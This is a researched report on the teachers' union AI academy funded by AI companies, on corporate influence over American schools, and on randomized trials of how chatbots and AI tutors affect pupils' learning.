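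According to Hispanic Engineer, the idea came from Roy Bahat, an AFT member who runs Bloomberg's venture capital arm. Weingarten, the union's president, had first discussed a partnership with Microsoft's Brad Smith in 2023. She later approached OpenAI because she wanted training that could use any company's tools.

Teachers design and lead the sessions, and the unions own the materials. In the union article *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026), academy instructor John Holleran says the companies have no part in writing the courses, though their staff sometimes visit to collect feedback and answer questions. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" to stay out of the curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). These assurances all come from the union's side,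 and no outside body seems to have reviewed the courses.

### What happens in a workshop

According to reporters, the companies were closely involved in the training at first, but less so over time. The day before the union announced the academy, Microsoft staff gave a product demonstration of Copilot to about 200 teachers in Manhattan. The teachers practised using it to write to parents and adapt lesson plans, and watched a video from Microsoft's Minecraft Education division.

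In September 2025, about 50 teachers attended a three-hour Saturday workshop in San Antonio. They made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and two tools designed for schools, in keeping with the promise to use several companies' products. Gecker describes teachers who left with practical ideas. One planned illustrated flashcards in English and Spanish, and another could now rewrite a difficult passage at each pupil's reading level or translate it into Pashto. But a photo caption with the article calls the workshop a "Microsoft AI skilling event", so some of the teachers may not have known whose workshop it was.

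At a more advanced workshop in New York in March 2026, about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using sources the teacher chooses. A science teacher wanted one to find gaps and confusing wording in his lessons, and a special-education teacher was building agents to help write and monitor pupils' individual plans. Others made agents that write letters to parents in the teacher's own style. Sparks (2026) reported in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* that experts warned such an agent can make teachers less likely to remember important details about their pupils.

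Microsoft was there too, and a team leader from its training programme explained why limiting an agent's sources makes it less likely to invent things. Not all the teachers favoured Microsoft's product. One had switched from ChatGPT to Claude the month before because she was worried about data privacy. The makers of both products fund the academy.

The courses also cover the risks of AI. The United Federation of Teachers (UFT), the AFT's New York City branch and its partner in the academy, lists a session on critical thinking and cognitive offloading on its *National Academy for AI Instruction* page. Shen (2026) reports in *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* that teachers at a workshop in May 2026 liked using AI to plan lessons but still feared that it would undermine pupils' thinking.

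### How many teachers it has reached

To train 400,000 people in five years at an even pace, the academy would have needed to train about 113,000 by early December 2026. The New York branch says it has offered more than 20 courses since September 2025 but gives no attendance figures. If each had run once for 50 people, about 1,000 teachers would have attended. The branch may have repeated its courses many times, but workshops of this size can't get near the target, because the academy would have to hold 1,600 of them a year.

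Most of the 400,000 will therefore have to learn online. AFT's *Courses* offers online modules, as well as sessions in New York and with the union's state branches. The *National Academy for AI Instruction* page on Share My Lesson, the union's site for teaching materials, repeats the goal but gives no running total.

The budget comes to $57.50 per teacher, which also has to pay for a headquarters in New York and more centres elsewhere. Thailand's almost entirely online programme certified more than 135,000 teachers in about six months, so the American target is feasible if a short online course counts as training. The AFT hasn't made clear what counts as training.

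### Weingarten's reasons and the members' objection

Weingarten took the money mainly because nobody else had offered any. On launch day, she announced support from three of the world's best-funded companies. In an email to members that day (AFT, 2025), she wrote that "no one is going to help us but us," citing the Trump administration's hostility to public education and its attempt to block AI regulation for a decade.

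Her other reason was to gain a "seat at the table" where the companies design their products. She argued that AI was already in schools and would be imposed on teachers who stayed away. UFT's *AI academy launches* quotes Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York branch, similarly saying that technology is "routinely weaponized against us" and that the academy would let teachers take control.

Some members thought the union was giving up control. Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and a member of the New York branch, told Singer, "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal." She and other critics feared that chatbots would automate central parts of the job, such as marking, and that the union was helping to train its members' replacements. A teacher in San Antonio also asked whether AI would replace teachers.

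Later events partly support both sides. The companies were slow to accept the union's standards on safety and privacy. Weingarten said in May 2026 that this was because they would have had to change their products. But the union announced an agreement on school data with Microsoft that September (AFT, 2026) and one with Anthropic in November (AFT, 2026). It might have won these agreements without the academy, since with 1.8 million members it has other ways to get a company's attention.

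The union has continued to push for limits on AI in schools despite taking money from AI developers. Less than a year after the launch, Weingarten called for elementary schools to keep AI away from pupils. In July 2026 delegates at the union's convention voted to campaign for limits on pupils' use of AI, protections in teachers' contracts and a congressional tax on AI developers, as Sparks (2026) reported in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*. They also re-elected Weingarten.

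Singer gave a less flattering explanation for the change, telling Fresh Air in *Understanding the tech giants' oversized influence in American schools* (2026) that Weingarten is a "very savvy politician" and that the public mood on AI had turned. Still, the sponsors' money did not stop Weingarten from changing her position.

### The comparison with drug companies

The Manhattan workshop reminded Singer of seminars drug companies used to organise for doctors. Adriane Fugh-Berman, a Georgetown University professor who studies the drug industry's influence on medicine, told her that "industry funds what helps industry". Singer adds that many parents would object if Exxon Mobil wrote their children's environmental science lessons.

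The comparison holds best for teachers' position. Teachers choose tools that pupils use and the district pays for, much as doctors choose drugs that patients take and someone else usually pays for. Both are busy and welcome free training, especially when it counts towards required continuing education, as several of the academy's courses do for teachers in New York.

The academy differs from a drug seminar in other ways. A drug company's seminar typically promotes its own medicine, while San Antonio's teachers also tried products from Google, which gave the academy nothing. The union can change the slides without asking Microsoft. A doctor's prescription also leads directly to a sale, whereas a teacher who likes a product still has to persuade the district to buy it. Free offers such as Claude for Teachers weaken this last difference, since teachers can start using them without a purchase.

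But a workshop that favors no company can still promote AI. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, but all three gain if teachers come to see chatbots as a normal part of the job. A teacher who spends a Saturday learning to make lesson plans with five AI tools may well leave with no favorite but strongly inclined to use one. The academy's session on cognitive offloading works against this, and Weingarten says she wants to be neither a "cheerleader" nor a "detractor". Still, the companies probably wouldn't keep paying for courses that persuaded teachers to do without AI.

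The seminar comparison is too harsh on the academy's courses, but it makes the system around them look better than it is, because schools lack protections that medicine has. American regulators require evidence that a drug works before a company can sell it, and federal law makes drug companies publish their payments to doctors. AI companies can sell schools a chatbot without proving that it helps pupils learn, and there doesn't seem to be a similar public register of what they spend on teachers.

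Weingarten seems to share much of this concern. When Singer asked her about the conflict, she said that some of the companies were in it for profit and that they and the union had "two fundamentally different goals". Her 2026 plan asks the federal government to pay for teacher training and research that are independent of AI developers. The union could test the academy's independence by asking teachers which tools they use before a course and six months after it.

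### The White House order and the pledges

In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth*, that called for schools to teach AI in every subject from kindergarten to grade 12. The White House then asked companies to pledge money, technology and training to make this possible. More than 100 had signed the pledge by October 2025, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and IBM.

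Cassimeda (2026) points out in *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft*, a hostile article on the World Socialist Web Site, that Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House pledge eight days before the academy's launch. Despite the timing, the academy probably wasn't a product of the pledge. A photograph in OpenAI's announcement shows Weingarten, Mulgrew and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signing the academy agreement on 10 June, about three weeks before the pledge, and the talks with Microsoft went back to 2023. If either company counts its academy grant towards the pledge, that grant is not extra money secured by the White House.

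The large sums are hard to check. Microsoft's $4 billion Elevate programme includes the grant to the AFT. It also seems to include a $325,000 grant to the National Education Association (NEA), the country's largest teachers' union, for short online courses meant to reach at least 10,000 members in their first school year. Together, the two union grants equal about 0.3% of the $4 billion.

| Who pays | For what | Amount promised | What is known of the spending |
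|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AFT academy | $12.5 million over five years | Courses running, payments by year not published |
| OpenAI | AFT academy | $8 million in cash and $2 million in kind over five years | Courses running, payments by year not published |
| Anthropic | AFT academy | $500,000 | Not published |
| Microsoft | NEA online courses | $325,000 | Reported as paid by October 2025 |
| Microsoft | Elevate, including the AFT grant | $4 billion | No breakdown found between cash and donated products |
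| Google | AI education and job training | $1 billion | No breakdown found between cash and donated products |
| US National Science Foundation | Two-year teacher training project | No figure found | Public grant |

There appears to be no public account of what the signatories have delivered. Companies can meet much of a pledge with their own products, and they decide how much those products are worth. At a meeting of the White House task force on AI education, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited the company's offer of free Gemini to American high schools, which Google would have good commercial reasons to make without a pledge. A useful account would list the cash each company has paid, by year and recipient, separately from donated software.

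The government is also contributing money through the National Science Foundation, which is paying for the training project in the table under Trump's order. The agency's acting head said the project would equip "thousands of educators", according to Education Week (2026). The grant weakens Weingarten's claim that nobody else would help, although it came after she made her agreement.

### Courses written by the companies

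Some companies pay for training and also write lessons. Apple offers American high schools a free computer science course in Swift, its language for writing iPhone apps. Microsoft offers a competing course built around Minecraft. Both are Advanced Placement courses, which teach university-level material in high school. Singer notes that no arms manufacturer has its own Advanced Placement physics course, and no drug company has its own biology course.

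A pupil who learns to program in Swift also learns ideas that carry over to other languages, so Apple's interest doesn't make the course bad. The risk is greater when a company teaches about its own conduct. In 2019 Google agreed to pay $170 million to settle regulators' allegations that YouTube had illegally collected children's data, and millions of schoolchildren have since taken Google's lessons on privacy. Those lessons may give sound advice about passwords, but Google is a questionable choice to teach children what companies do with their data.

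Singer said on Fresh Air that when she asks companies what AI literacy means, they sometimes say it means learning to use their particular chatbot. She would also include where these tools come from, who profits from them and how they can be biased. A maths teacher in Oakland, California, already covers some of this in a weekly class, where pupils examine inventions from TikTok to ChatGPT and ask who built them and who gains.

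### From Code.org to CodeAI

The companies have run a campaign like this before. In 2011 and 2012, Google and Microsoft executives began complaining that schools weren't teaching enough children computer science. In 2013 Code.org, a Seattle non-profit with funding from both companies, released a video starring Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg. The group later helped persuade dozens of states to pass laws promoting computer science in schools.

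The founders had studied computer science at Harvard and done well from it, and they wanted children to have the same chance. They had also invested in technology companies, including Facebook and Dropbox, and knew how hard those companies competed for programmers. In *Natasha Singer Details Tech’s Grip on Public Schools* (Hendrix, 2026), Singer said the founders had good intentions.

The campaign helped pupils less than the video had promised. More of them studied computer science at school and university, but by 2026 software engineers were generating much of their code with AI, and many new graduates were struggling to find work. Code.org renamed itself CodeAI that year. Its early supporters could reasonably argue that nobody in 2013 foresaw chatbots that write software, and that banks, drug companies and retailers hired many of the programmers.

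It is also unclear how much the companies gained. Singer thinks they mainly gained goodwill, because the largest technology companies still hire mostly from elite universities, and she doesn't know how much they benefited from the extra graduates. The episode is a better example of what happens when schools rely on employers to predict which skills children will need than of a successful plot to train cheap staff. Employers can change their minds in a year or two, but a state that has passed a law, written a curriculum and trained teachers needs much longer to change course.

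Technology companies also fund an association of teachers who might question such campaigns. The Computer Science Teachers Association represents nearly 10,000 teachers, and its biggest donors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Bryan Twarek, one of its vice presidents, told Singer that industry doesn't drive curriculum or policy decisions in other subjects, "and we probably shouldn't" have that in computer science either. The donations evidently haven't silenced the association, although its members can't know which criticisms it has withheld.

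### What counts as lobbying

Most of this spending isn't lobbying in the legal sense. In the United States, lobbying broadly means paying people to contact legislators or officials about particular decisions. Companies that do much of it at federal level must report their lobbying spending every quarter. Their reports list the subjects they raised but give one total for all of them, so Google's and Microsoft's filings don't show how much they spent on lobbying about schools and how much on competition law or data centres. States make much of education law and have their own disclosure rules.

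Lobbying reports don't normally include grants to unions or teachers' associations, which are philanthropy, or free workshops on Copilot, which are closer to marketing. A donation to a charity that then campaigns for new laws usually doesn't count as the donor's own lobbying either. Microsoft's donations to Code.org helped to promote state computer science laws with less disclosure than lobbying by its own staff, which would probably have put at least some of the spending on record.

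Apple combined teacher training, lesson materials and lobbying in the early 1980s. Steve Jobs wanted to give every American school a computer but couldn't afford it, so he lobbied Congress for a tax break on donated machines. Congress didn't pass it, but California did, and Apple gave a computer to nearly every school in the state. Jobs seems to have sincerely believed that computers would make children more creative, but Apple also hoped the children would ask their parents to buy one.

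The AFT academy could also influence policy, since a union flyer, AFT (2025), describes it as a "policy resource center" as well as a place for training. The policies the union has adopted so far would cost its sponsors money.

### Do the companies fill a gap?

Smith answers critics that private donors are making up for a public sector that hasn't done its job. He told Singer that public education shouldn't have to work this way but that the arrangement was better than nothing, and asked where computer science would be if the industry hadn't stepped in. Maggie Johnson, who runs Google's philanthropic arm, points to the millions of underserved pupils who have received free coding materials from the company.

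Only 18% of American public-school teachers told Gallup that they had received formal guidance from administrators on using AI tools. The academy plans to focus on widening access to training, particularly in high-need districts, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site.

A shortage of public money is a less convincing explanation. American public schools spend more than $30 billion a year on hardware and software, by Singer's estimate, and the academy costs $4.6 million a year. The AFT could cover that by charging each member about $2.50 a year. The obstacles are organisational, and a union or a federal agency could overcome them without help from Microsoft. Many AFT members are nurses or other workers who might object to paying for teachers' courses, and no single school district has much reason to fund a national academy.

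Companies also choose which new subjects to promote. Singer told Smith that schools had rushed into coding while neglecting data science, which teaches pupils to judge statistics in the news and would be useful to far more of them. No trillion-dollar company was campaigning for data science. Smith agreed that schools should teach all the new subjects. But the industry had put its money into coding, which would train its future programmers, and it is now doing the same for AI.

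The AFT's proposed tax would let governments decide how to spend the companies' money. When Weingarten announced the plan in May 2026, it wasn't clear whether other large technology companies would pay it as well as AI developers. She wanted the proceeds to go to the jobs that AI disrupts, so the academy would still need a sponsor.

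## What experiments show about chatbots and learning

A pupil who practises maths with a chatbot can get more answers right during the lesson and then do worse alone in the exam. Cognitive offloading, in which the pupil leaves the hard part to the chatbot, would explain this. Researchers disagree about how often it happens in real classrooms and how far good design or teaching can prevent it. Results from the large trials published by December 2026 range from clear gains to a substantial loss.

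### Better practice, worse exams

Much of the argument about chatbots and learning started with an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) compared three ways of practising maths. Nearly 1,000 pupils from about 50 ordinary classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

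Some pupils practised with a plain chatbot that they could ask for the answers. It ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Others used an AI tutor, built on the same model, that gave hints but not the solution. A control group practised without AI. All the pupils then took a test without AI.

Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the control group but scored 17% lower on the test, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Those with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly but scored about the same as the control group on the test.

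The 2024 version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* suggests that pupils used GPT-4 as a "crutch". Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they had learned. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask pupils or teachers whether a chatbot helps.

Holding back the answers removed most of the harm, but pupils with the guarded tutor learned nothing extra, even though they solved more than twice as many practice problems. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them answers. Estonian pupils made a similar complaint about their app. Study modes work on the same principle as the guarded tutor, so the Turkish trial is evidence that they are safer than an ordinary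 chatbot, but not that they are better than a textbook.

The trial covered one school and six hours of practice, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer chatbots explain better and make fewer mistakes. But a chatbot that is nearly always right is more tempting to copy from, so better models won't necessarily do less harm.

### Offloading outside the classroom

Records of ordinary study show signs of the same behaviour. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, a maths practice program sold by their employer, McGraw Hill. They compared written word problems, which a student can easily give to a chatbot, with problems that require working on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on the word problems fell by 31.3% among high-school pupils, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle-school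 pupils, with no detectable change in grade 5.

This wasn't a randomized trial, so something else may have affected word problems in those years. Still, the age pattern is what one would expect if chatbots were responsible, since older students use them more. Cosyn and Kurd-Misto also report that students built less knowledge. FutureEd, an American education think tank, warns that a single study can't settle how much harm AI is doing. It also cites a separate report from Anthropic that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

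Students who study for less time don't always learn less, since one who gets a clear explanation in one minute may learn as much as one who stays stuck for five. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had Middlebury College undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a supervised room, some with AI and some without. Students who had used AI did better on a test without it immediately afterward, and still did somewhat better a week later. They had spent a larger share of their time reading and searching for information, and a smaller share writing.

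The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. That fits the offloading explanation, although the more diligent students may have chosen to use it as a tutor.

*AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, reports an experiment with 334 university students. Some had only a textbook, some got an AI tutor after first reading alone, and some had the tutor throughout. Access to the tutor raised exam results by 0.23 standard deviations. Students with unrestricted access beat those who had to read first by 0.21 standard deviations, the opposite of what the Turkish results would suggest. The students were preparing for an exam with a reward for doing well, so a finished answer was probably of little use to them unless they understood it.

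### Lessons planned around a chatbot

The best-documented gain in ordinary school lessons comes from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 pupils, all aged 13 or over, in 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the maths classes. For eight weeks, teachers in those classes used Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly maths periods. All the teachers, including those in the control group, received the same one-day training.

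In each Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it in pairs at a shared device, the class discussed it, and the teacher summed up. According to Google's analysis, pupils mainly wanted direct answers in only 5% of conversations. About 69% of pupils used Gemini for at least the 12 hours the researchers had requested.

The Gemini classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large as the estimate.

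Google equates the gain from 12 hours of lessons to between 1.2 and 1.7 extra years of progress. That conversion implies that pupils in poorer countries usually gain only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year. Where pupils normally learn faster, the same gain would equal far fewer months of progress.

Stronger pupils benefited more. If the effect rose steadily with pupils' starting level, as Google assumes in its model, a pupil who began one standard deviation above the average gained about 0.45, while a pupil who began one below gained about 0.06. Google acknowledges this problem and suspects that motivation, reading ability and digital skills limited weaker pupils' gains.

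Google ran the trial of its own product, which is a reason for some caution, but it registered its plan in advance and paid an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. The AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, shows that 1,637 pupils took the final test and 1,423 had complete results. Losing about a fifth of the pupils would matter if different kinds of pupil had dropped out of the two groups. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) announced the results for Google DeepMind in June, and the company is running similar trials in other countries.

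World Bank researchers found a slightly larger gain in Benin City, in Nigeria's Edo state. They invited first-year pupils at nine public secondary schools to an after-school English programme and chose participants by lottery from the 52% who were interested. Over six weeks, participants attended twelve 90-minute sessions, where they used ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4) with guidance from teachers. They scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. In English alone, the gain was 0.23 standard deviations.

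The Nigerian pupils also got up to 18 extra hours of supervised study, which might have helped them even without ChatGPT. In Sierra Leone, Gemini replaced some ordinary lessons, so extra time doesn't explain the result, but the Gemini classes also got devices and a new lesson structure. Google says the teachers' role was as essential as Gemini's. Both trials are much better evidence than El Salvador's pilot, which had no control group, but neither can separate the chatbot's effect from that of the lessons built around it.

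### Two years in Tennessee

A much longer trial in Hamilton County, Tennessee, came closer to isolating the tutor's effect. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 18 schools from 2024 to 2026. The pupils were behind in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks questions rather than giving answers.

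Pupils in the chosen grades gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, which would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 52nd or 53rd percentile. The researchers estimate that a pupil who took part throughout the second year gained 0.14, enough to reach about the 56th percentile. The programme costs roughly $15 per pupil a year, so even a small gain may be good value compared with human tutoring, which often costs thousands of dollars.

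Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers the larger figure, 0.14. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he stresses that his organisation had no part in designing or running the study. The larger figure is useful to parents of a pupil who stays in the programme, but it will be too high if pupils who left early kept some of the benefit. The smaller figure is a better guide for a district deciding whether to buy the software.

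Neither figure shows that the AI tutor helped. Earlier studies of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains per hour of practice, and Oreopoulos and Low write that "nothing in the achievement data requires the AI tutor to explain it."

Most pupils barely used the tutor. In the second year, 96% sent it at least one message, but the typical pupil contacted it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages pupils sent:

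- 39% were bare answers to the tutor's own questions;
- 24% were clicks on suggested prompts;
- 15% contained a mathematical question or some reasoning;
- 13% were low-effort replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer;
- 9% were off-task, including a request for an essay on the history of pizza.

In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but pupils' use of it did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the technology is ready for a keen pupil who wants a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way."

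This doesn't seem to be because chatbots are poor at explaining things. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutoring with human tutoring and no tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate school entrance exam, and found that students gained about as much from AI as from a person. Google and the British company Eedi tested an AI tutor on 165 pupils in UK secondary schools, with a human tutor checking each message before it went out. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), they report that pupils who had AI help solved 66.2% of new problems, against 60.7% for those with human tutors alone. The software started a conversation when a pupil's answer revealed a misunderstanding, so the pupil didn't have to ask for help.

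A second experiment in Hamilton County tested whether pupils could be given a reason to use the tutor. In spring 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues assigned more than 6,000 middle-school pupils to the same maths software with or without an AI tutor. Half of the versions required pupils to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so a pupil who used the tutor only to get past one question would still be stuck on the next.

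Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly but needed fewer attempts to correct their mistakes. On a test about a week later, those who had both the tutor and the three-in-a-row rule scored about three percentage points higher on the main topic they had practised than those who had only the rule. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. The effect is small and comes from one assignment, but the comparison is unusually clean because both groups used the same software.

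Teachers can also influence how much pupils use an AI tutor. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a maths program called Goblins that 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona could use during the 2025–26 school year. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. Half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study wasn't randomized, so the pupils who used the program more may have been more motivated to begin with. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

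### Lower grades at the University of Maryland

In 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported on a test of the University of Maryland's own chatbot in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. They studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025, and randomly assigned half of the instructors to add the chatbot to their course websites. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on each instructor's own materials.

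Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the assistant. A loss of that size would move a student from the middle to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses the estimated loss was 0.29, but that result was not statistically significant. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more than twice as much as the others. Students with access to the assistant also participated much less in quizzes, discussions and other activities on the course website.

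Cognitive offloading to the assistant can hardly explain the whole loss, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used it. If the loss came entirely from them, they would have had to fall by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, makes a similar objection and adds that about 40% of those who used the assistant did so in only one session.

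Access might have lowered grades in some other way, for example if instructors with the assistant gave less help themselves. But chance is at least as likely an explanation, because with only 30 instructors, one or two strict markers in the group with the assistant could noticeably lower its average. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI tutors harm learning, but good evidence that putting one on a course website doesn't get students to use it.

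The assistant also wasn't set up to do much tutoring. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had its tutor mode on at the end of the term. About 74% of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on students' own work.

Jennifer King Rice, the university's provost, who commissioned and co-wrote the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that it had produced no clear findings. Sensibly, the university is still withholding the assistant from the wider student body.

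A larger university trial, published in November, found the opposite. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers about 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own courses. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the results came from supervised paper exams, where students couldn't use AI. Instructors who design a tool for their own course are probably more likely to build it into the work they assign, which few of Maryland's instructors seem to have done.

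Teaching students how to use a chatbot may help too. In a trial of the university chatbot GPT-UAI, encouraging students to use it raised reported use by 11 percentage points but did not improve their midterm results. Guidance on how to use it raised final exam results by 0.21 standard deviations.

### When the teacher uses the chatbot

Giving chatbots only to teachers may not avoid the risk to pupils, contrary to the assumption behind many of the companies' teacher-only offers. In a trial led by Alp Sungu of the University of Pennsylvania, who also worked on the Turkish study, pupils whose teachers had an AI teaching assistant felt less motivated to learn, according to FutureEd. Those with weaker teachers also scored lower on standardized final exams. Sungu suspects that some of the teachers used AI "as a crutch".

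The pupils found these classes less interesting, less enjoyable and less important, according to *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026). One explanation is that a teacher reading out generated material may not know why each part of the lesson is there, as she would if she had planned it herself, and may not be able to adjust it when the class is confused.

Other evidence is more favourable. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford research review by Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), found that teachers who used AI to prepare lessons saved time without reducing the quality of their lessons. A good lesson plan doesn't guarantee a good lesson, however. The review also found that AI feedback helped human tutors teach better, particularly less experienced ones.

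### The warnings critics cite most

Critics of AI in schools often cite studies that didn't involve schools. In a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, 319 working adults described their own use of AI, and those who trusted it more reported less critical thinking. People are poor judges of how hard they are thinking, though, and it can be reasonable to think less about a routine email. The results are a good reason to study whether AI reduces critical thinking in pupils, but they don't show whether it does.

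In the MIT brain-recording study, 54 adults wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. Those using ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and had more trouble quoting from their own essays. The trouble with quoting is easier to interpret, because people are unlikely to remember sentences they didn't write. The study was small and included no school exam, so it doesn't show lasting damage to the brain or to learning, although newspapers and campaigners have often said that it does.

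Brookings concluded in January 2026 that the risks of generative AI for children's education currently outweigh the benefits. It based this judgement on interviews in many countries and a review of several hundred studies, rather than a new experiment. It considered risks to children's relationships and emotional development, which the trials above didn't measure, but it published its conclusion before most of the large school trials came out. *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* (Burns, 2026), also published by Brookings, discusses how AI could work alongside human tutors.

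The Stanford review may be the best guide to how little researchers knew when governments signed their agreements. Fesler and colleagues judged that only 20 of the more than 800 papers available by October 2025 gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested AI on pupils in American schools. Students generally did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work without it. Tools that guided pupils through a problem looked more promising than general chatbots.

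Stanford SCALE's update, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), reports that the number of such papers had risen to 52 by November 2026 and that five of the new ones covered pupils using AI in American schools. Stanford still warns against applying the findings broadly to American schools. Five studies are very few for a country with tens of millions of pupils and dozens of competing products.

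### Why the results differ

The table shows where an average pupil would rank if only that pupil's score changed by the estimated effect and scores followed a normal distribution. It omits the Turkish trial because the trial's published percentages can't be converted without knowing how widely the scores were spread.

| Trial | Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | Pupil at the 50th percentile moves to about |
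|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Ordinary maths lessons | +0.26 | 60th |
| Nigeria, six weeks | No after-school programme | +0.31 | 62nd |
| Tennessee, per school year | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 | 52nd to 53rd |
| Maryland, one term | Same course without the assistant | −0.37 | 36th |
| 19 universities | Courses without the instructors' AI tools | +0.32 | 63rd |
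| Fischer and colleagues | Textbook only | +0.23 | 59th |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. The confidence interval for Sierra Leone includes the Tennessee estimate, so the chatbot could have had the same small effect in both places. A ministry that expects an effect of 0.26 because one trial found it will probably see a smaller one.

The difference in results probably owes a good deal to what pupils would have had without the tutor. In Tennessee, control pupils sat in groups of four to eight with a teacher or specialist, and at 14 of the 18 schools at least some of them used other maths software. Sierra Leone has few qualified teachers, particularly in rural areas. The same tutor will appear more effective where ordinary teaching is weaker, which is a point in favour of the companies' plans for poor countries. But pupils there need electricity, devices and enough reading ability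 to follow a written conversation.

Supervision also matters, and it has to cover what pupils do with the chatbot. In Tennessee, pupils had to attend practice sessions with an adult present, but they could choose whether to ask the tutor for help. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts and then discussed the work with the whole class, so a pair that had ignored Gemini might have had little to contribute. Most of the national agreements specify how many people will get accounts or training, but few describe lessons in this much detail.

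Researchers also measure different things. Scores on practice problems done with AI help show what the pupil and chatbot can do together, which may be useful at work, but schools usually want to know what the pupil can do alone. Course grades can also reflect AI help, because they can include homework, and students in Maryland's control group could use ChatGPT for that. Supervised exams without AI are the clearest test of what someone has learned.

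A company that tests its own product can choose the setting most likely to suit it and decide what to publish. Google plans to release a report on each of its trials as they finish, which will be a useful check if it also publishes the disappointing ones. But independent researchers aren't always more negative, as the World Bank's results in Nigeria show. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, concludes that even students using tutors designed to withhold answers haven't consistently done better than students learning without AI.

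### Young children and lasting effects

There is the least evidence about young children, who still have the most basic skills to learn. All the pupils in the Sierra Leone trial were at least 13, those in Tennessee were in middle school, and most of the other experiments involved high-school pupils or adults. None of the experiments shows what happens when seven-year-olds who are learning to write can have a chatbot do it for them.

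The best trials with younger pupils mostly show that these children don't use the software. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools. Nearly half of the children who worked without a human helper never used it, and the others averaged two to five minutes a week. They were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions, according to LA School Report.

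Adding a person to keep the children engaged raised average use by one to four minutes a week but didn't improve their reading. K-12 Dive reports that some of these helpers were middle-school pupils, and that the children who used the tutor were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to need special education. Schools can learn little from these trials about whether regular use would help or harm young children, because so few children used the tutor regularly.

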